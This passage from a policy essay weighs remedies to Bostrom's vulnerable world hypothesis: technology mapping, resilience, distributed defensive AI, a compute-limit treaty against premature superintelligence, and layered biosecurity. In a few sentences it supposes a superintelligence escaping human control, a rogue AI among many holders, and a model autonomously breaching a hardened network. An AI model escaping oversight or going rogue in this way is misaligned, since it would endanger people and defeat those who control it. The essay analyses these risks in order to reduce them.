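Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too soon on steering which technologies get invented. He compares the problem to repairing a car. It has tens of thousands of parts, but a mechanic can work from a rough idea of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. He wants a similar map of technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, showing which inventions lead to others. Researchers could then identify the dangerous technologies, Bostrom's "black balls", and avoid developing them. Ćirković says methods already exist for parts of this task, such as patent analysis, expert surveys and mathematical ways of ranking technologies under uncertainty.

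Ćirković expects critics to say that the task is too complex, and he answers that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. In 1949, for example, even von Neumann concluded that computer technology had reached its limits. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the map is impossible, but such examples don't show that anyone can make it. The mechanic in his analogy also learned from thousands of broken cars which parts fail, whereas nobody has a collection of civilizations that drew a black ball to study.

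A successful map would also be dangerous, because it would show attackers as well as governments where the black balls are. If it listed 1,000 lines of research and marked ten as dangerous, it would cut an attacker's search from 1,000 lines of research to ten. Leaving the ten out might not help, because attackers could learn as much from the omission. In the "easy nukes" scenario, Roosevelt bans nuclear physics without explanation, and unemployed physicists start guessing why. Nielsen observes that people who worry about such dangers are often reluctant to describe them in detail, and he thinks this reluctance is wise.

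A rough public map would be safer than one governments keep secret, because outsiders could check it for mistakes and tell whether officials were using it to block rivals' research. It could show which defences should come before which broad fields of research, without describing any weapon.

### Preparing to be hit

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to put much more effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of a broad set of defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on keeping the models away from dangerous people.

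Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is the history of the internet. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, paying people to report flaws and getting better at issuing fixes. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed humans for years. Although they were free for anyone to use, they came to be used mainly for defence.

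This is good evidence that a society can absorb a sudden advantage for attackers, but not proof that it always will. The older programs find flaws, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network from start to finish for a median cost of $168. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced AI may help in the short run.

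In biology, they would add obstacles to the steps that come after getting information, by screening DNA orders better and tracking dangerous materials more closely. They would also have trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Resilience can also keep a disaster from counting as devastation under the hypothesis. Suppose an attack would kill 20 per cent of humanity, half of them through the famine and disorder that followed. If stored food and backup power saved that half, the toll would be 10 per cent, which is below Bostrom's threshold on deaths. The attack would then not count as devastation, provided that the world economy also recovered, but it would still kill 800 million people, so the world would not be safe.

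Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience is neglected because it requires so many people to act. Legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and somebody must help thousands of hospitals and small towns. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and putting the burden on the firms that created the risk is satisfying. They warn that such restrictions are brittle, since one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat them. A government that struggles to fund better security for hospitals would presumably also struggle to oversee a superintelligence.

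### Defensive AI in many hands

If attackers have powerful AI, defenders will need it too, and somebody has to decide who gets it. In late 2026 Buterin criticized "Plan C", a strategy that the blogger Scott Alexander had discussed. Under this plan, safety-minded AI companies would seek a decisive lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin replied that such a closed race could make even the safety-minded companies distrust one another, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He would rather spread defensive abilities widely, keep models open to many users, and split a model's weights among several holders so that none could run it alone. He also wants cryptographic checks and international oversight, as EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported.

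Spreading power makes a takeover harder but misuse more likely. If each holder of a powerful AI independently has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it within ten years, the chance that at least one of 50 holders does so is about 39 per cent. But a rogue among 50 would face 49 others with similar tools, while a single holder might face no opposition.

Whether many AIs can keep a rogue one in check depends on what the rogue can do. If it attacks computer networks, the others can repair them and fight back. If it designs a pathogen that nobody can contain, the others will respond too late. Wide distribution is therefore a good policy for AI that finds software flaws or designs vaccines, but a bad one for AI that can produce a weapon that has no defence against it. However, one general-purpose model may be able to do all of these things.

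### A treaty about one technology

Some dangers require states to act together, but a treaty can cover one technology without putting anyone in charge of the world. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted a detailed example in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and they think a superintelligence that escaped human control would plausibly cause human extinction.

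Their draft would forbid developers from using more than 10^24 total calculations to train a model. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring, and below 10^22 they could train freely. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 calculations.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 would take roughly two years to reach the upper limit, so a secret project would need many more.

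Limits on chips would not be enough by themselves. Each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of what it was. At that rate, after just over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could produce a model as capable as the largest permitted today. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to check. They warn that without this ban, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those.

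For most people, this would be far less intrusive than the Panopticon, because they could go on using existing AI and nobody would film them. It would still be very intrusive for a small group. Inspectors would have continuing access to data centres, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by studying supply chains and electricity use. Governments would interview AI researchers and encourage their colleagues to report them. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If there are 20,000, that is one person in 400,000 worldwide.

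Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but countries could go further to disrupt a forbidden project. If the project belonged to a nuclear power, disrupting it could start the kind of war that other treaties exist to prevent. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments might misuse the monitoring. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be worse. This is a good argument against an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that every part of their plan is necessary.

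The treaty's proponents admit that the political will for it does not exist. If it did, the treaty would also stop anyone from building a superintelligent enforcer until the restrictions ended, perhaps decades later. One possible condition for lifting them is years of success in making AI do what people intend.

The same approach could work for other technologies with a similar bottleneck. It suits AI because a few companies make the advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Nobody could run an inspection system like this for glass, metal and batteries.

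### Whose security?

Even a treaty run by people gives someone power. Under the draft AI agreement, the governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and admit others as necessary. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether policies made in humanity's name might really serve the states strong enough to speak for it.

Hobson and Corry are responding to Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations who wanted to apply the idea of security to the survival of humanity. They draw on a theory of security politics which holds that people accept exceptional measures they would otherwise reject when leaders persuade them that something they value may not survive a threat. A threat usually comes from an identifiable source, but a risk can be anything that makes a future disaster possible. A government that claims emergency powers against risks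 may therefore always have reasons to extend them.

Hobson and Corry regard Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of where this thinking may lead. They rely partly on other critics who overstate his position by describing him as advocating exceptional measures, but their warning doesn't depend on that description. They point to past violence committed in the name of humanity and civilization, and fear that "existential security" would become the business of a global elite within the existing hierarchy of states.

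They pose this as a question and do not show that it has happened to any policy against existential risk. The worry is strongest for an enforcer with a broad mandate, because whoever defines the danger also decides whom to police. A treaty with published limits leaves less room for interpretation. But the two countries that lead in AI could still use it to stop others from catching up, so it is important that they accept the same inspections. Buterin similarly rejects a plan for the United States to win the race and then force limits on China. He thinks that if people must accept limits, the limits should apply to everyone equally.

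### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom considered several of these remedies in 2019 and found that none works in every case. Governments can try to keep dangerous information from spreading, but other scientists may rediscover it, so he regards censorship as a stopgap at best. Restricting materials and equipment is "a great way" to reduce some dangers, but it fails if too much of the economy needs the ingredients, or if they are already widespread when somebody discovers the danger. Deterrence makes sense for most criminals, but not for the apocalyptic residual.

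Bostrom also doubts that caution would help much. Greater care at one laboratory would do almost nothing about a weapon that anyone can make, and little about an arms race. It could prevent a Type-0 accident, but only if less careful laboratories don't repeat the experiment. Assessing a risk helps only if somebody acts on the assessment.

Differential development also fails against weapons that stay much harder to stop than to build. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technology people have. His example is a cheap method of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. The only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it.

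Bostrom is right that no remedy protects against every black ball. But under his hypothesis, the world needs to leave the semi-anarchic condition only as far as each technology requires. Screening DNA orders is a narrow kind of preventive policing, and an AI treaty is a narrow kind of global governance. These measures might be enough for some black balls.

### Could several partial remedies be enough?

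A set of remedies doesn't have to cover every possible black ball to be better than an enforcer. It has to lower the total risk so far that the enforcer's remaining benefit no longer justifies its dangers. Suppose the 20 per cent risk of devastation in the earlier example comes from four sources:

| Source | Risk now | Remedies remove | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 10% | Four fifths | 2% |
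| Advanced AI | 4% | Half | 2% |
| New weapons held by states | 4% | Half | 2% |
| Inventions nobody has imagined | 2% | Nothing | 2% |
| Total | 20% | | 8% |

Suppose a working enforcer would reduce the total risk to 2 per cent, and its failure would be five times as bad as devastation. The partial remedies would then lower the highest acceptable chance of failure from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. This would make the enforcer much harder to justify, but the remedies would leave a quarter of the remaining risk untouched.

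The result depends on how much of the risk comes from unimagined inventions, which nobody knows. If they accounted for 15 of the 20 percentage points, even perfect remedies against everything else would leave a risk of 15 per cent, and the limit on the enforcer's failure would be about 2.6 per cent. Someone who expects most black balls to be surprises has good reason to want a general remedy, but an enforcer would provide one only if it could foresee those inventions or stop them without foreseeing them.

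### When every layer fails at once

Several mediocre defences against a single danger can add up to a very good one. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, divide protection against pathogens into four main layers: delay, detect, withstand and combat. For example, screening DNA orders could delay an attacker, testing sewage could detect an outbreak, clean air and masks could help people withstand it, and vaccines could combat it.

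If each of the four layers failed to prevent a catastrophe one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all four would fail in only one attack in 10,000. With 100 attacks a year, the annual risk of catastrophe would be 1 per cent, the same as with police who stopped 99.99 per cent of attacks.

But the layers may share a weakness, because screening lists, sewage tests and vaccines all depend on someone knowing what to look for, and stockpiled masks may go unused until someone raises the alarm. Suppose one attack in 100 uses a pathogen so unfamiliar that every layer fails.

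| Layers | Annual risk if failures are independent | Annual risk if 1 attack in 100 defeats every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 87% |
| 3 | 10% | 67% |
| 4 | 1% | 64% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 63% |

When layers of defence share a weakness, adding two more of the same kind provides almost no extra protection. Reducing the shared weakness helps far more. If only one attack in 1,000 defeated every layer, four layers would bring the annual risk down to about 10 per cent.

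The best additions are therefore defences that work for a different reason from the existing ones. An air filter that runs all the time removes germs whether or not anyone has identified them. Stored food also helps without a correct diagnosis. Layers can also fail together because they share an electricity supply or a government budget, so it helps if different countries and organizations run them.

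An enforcer that took over screening, detection and response would replace these separate layers with one. With enough foresight, it might recognize an unfamiliar pathogen that the separate layers would have missed. But if an attacker deceived it, or it misjudged a danger, no other defence would be left to catch the mistake.
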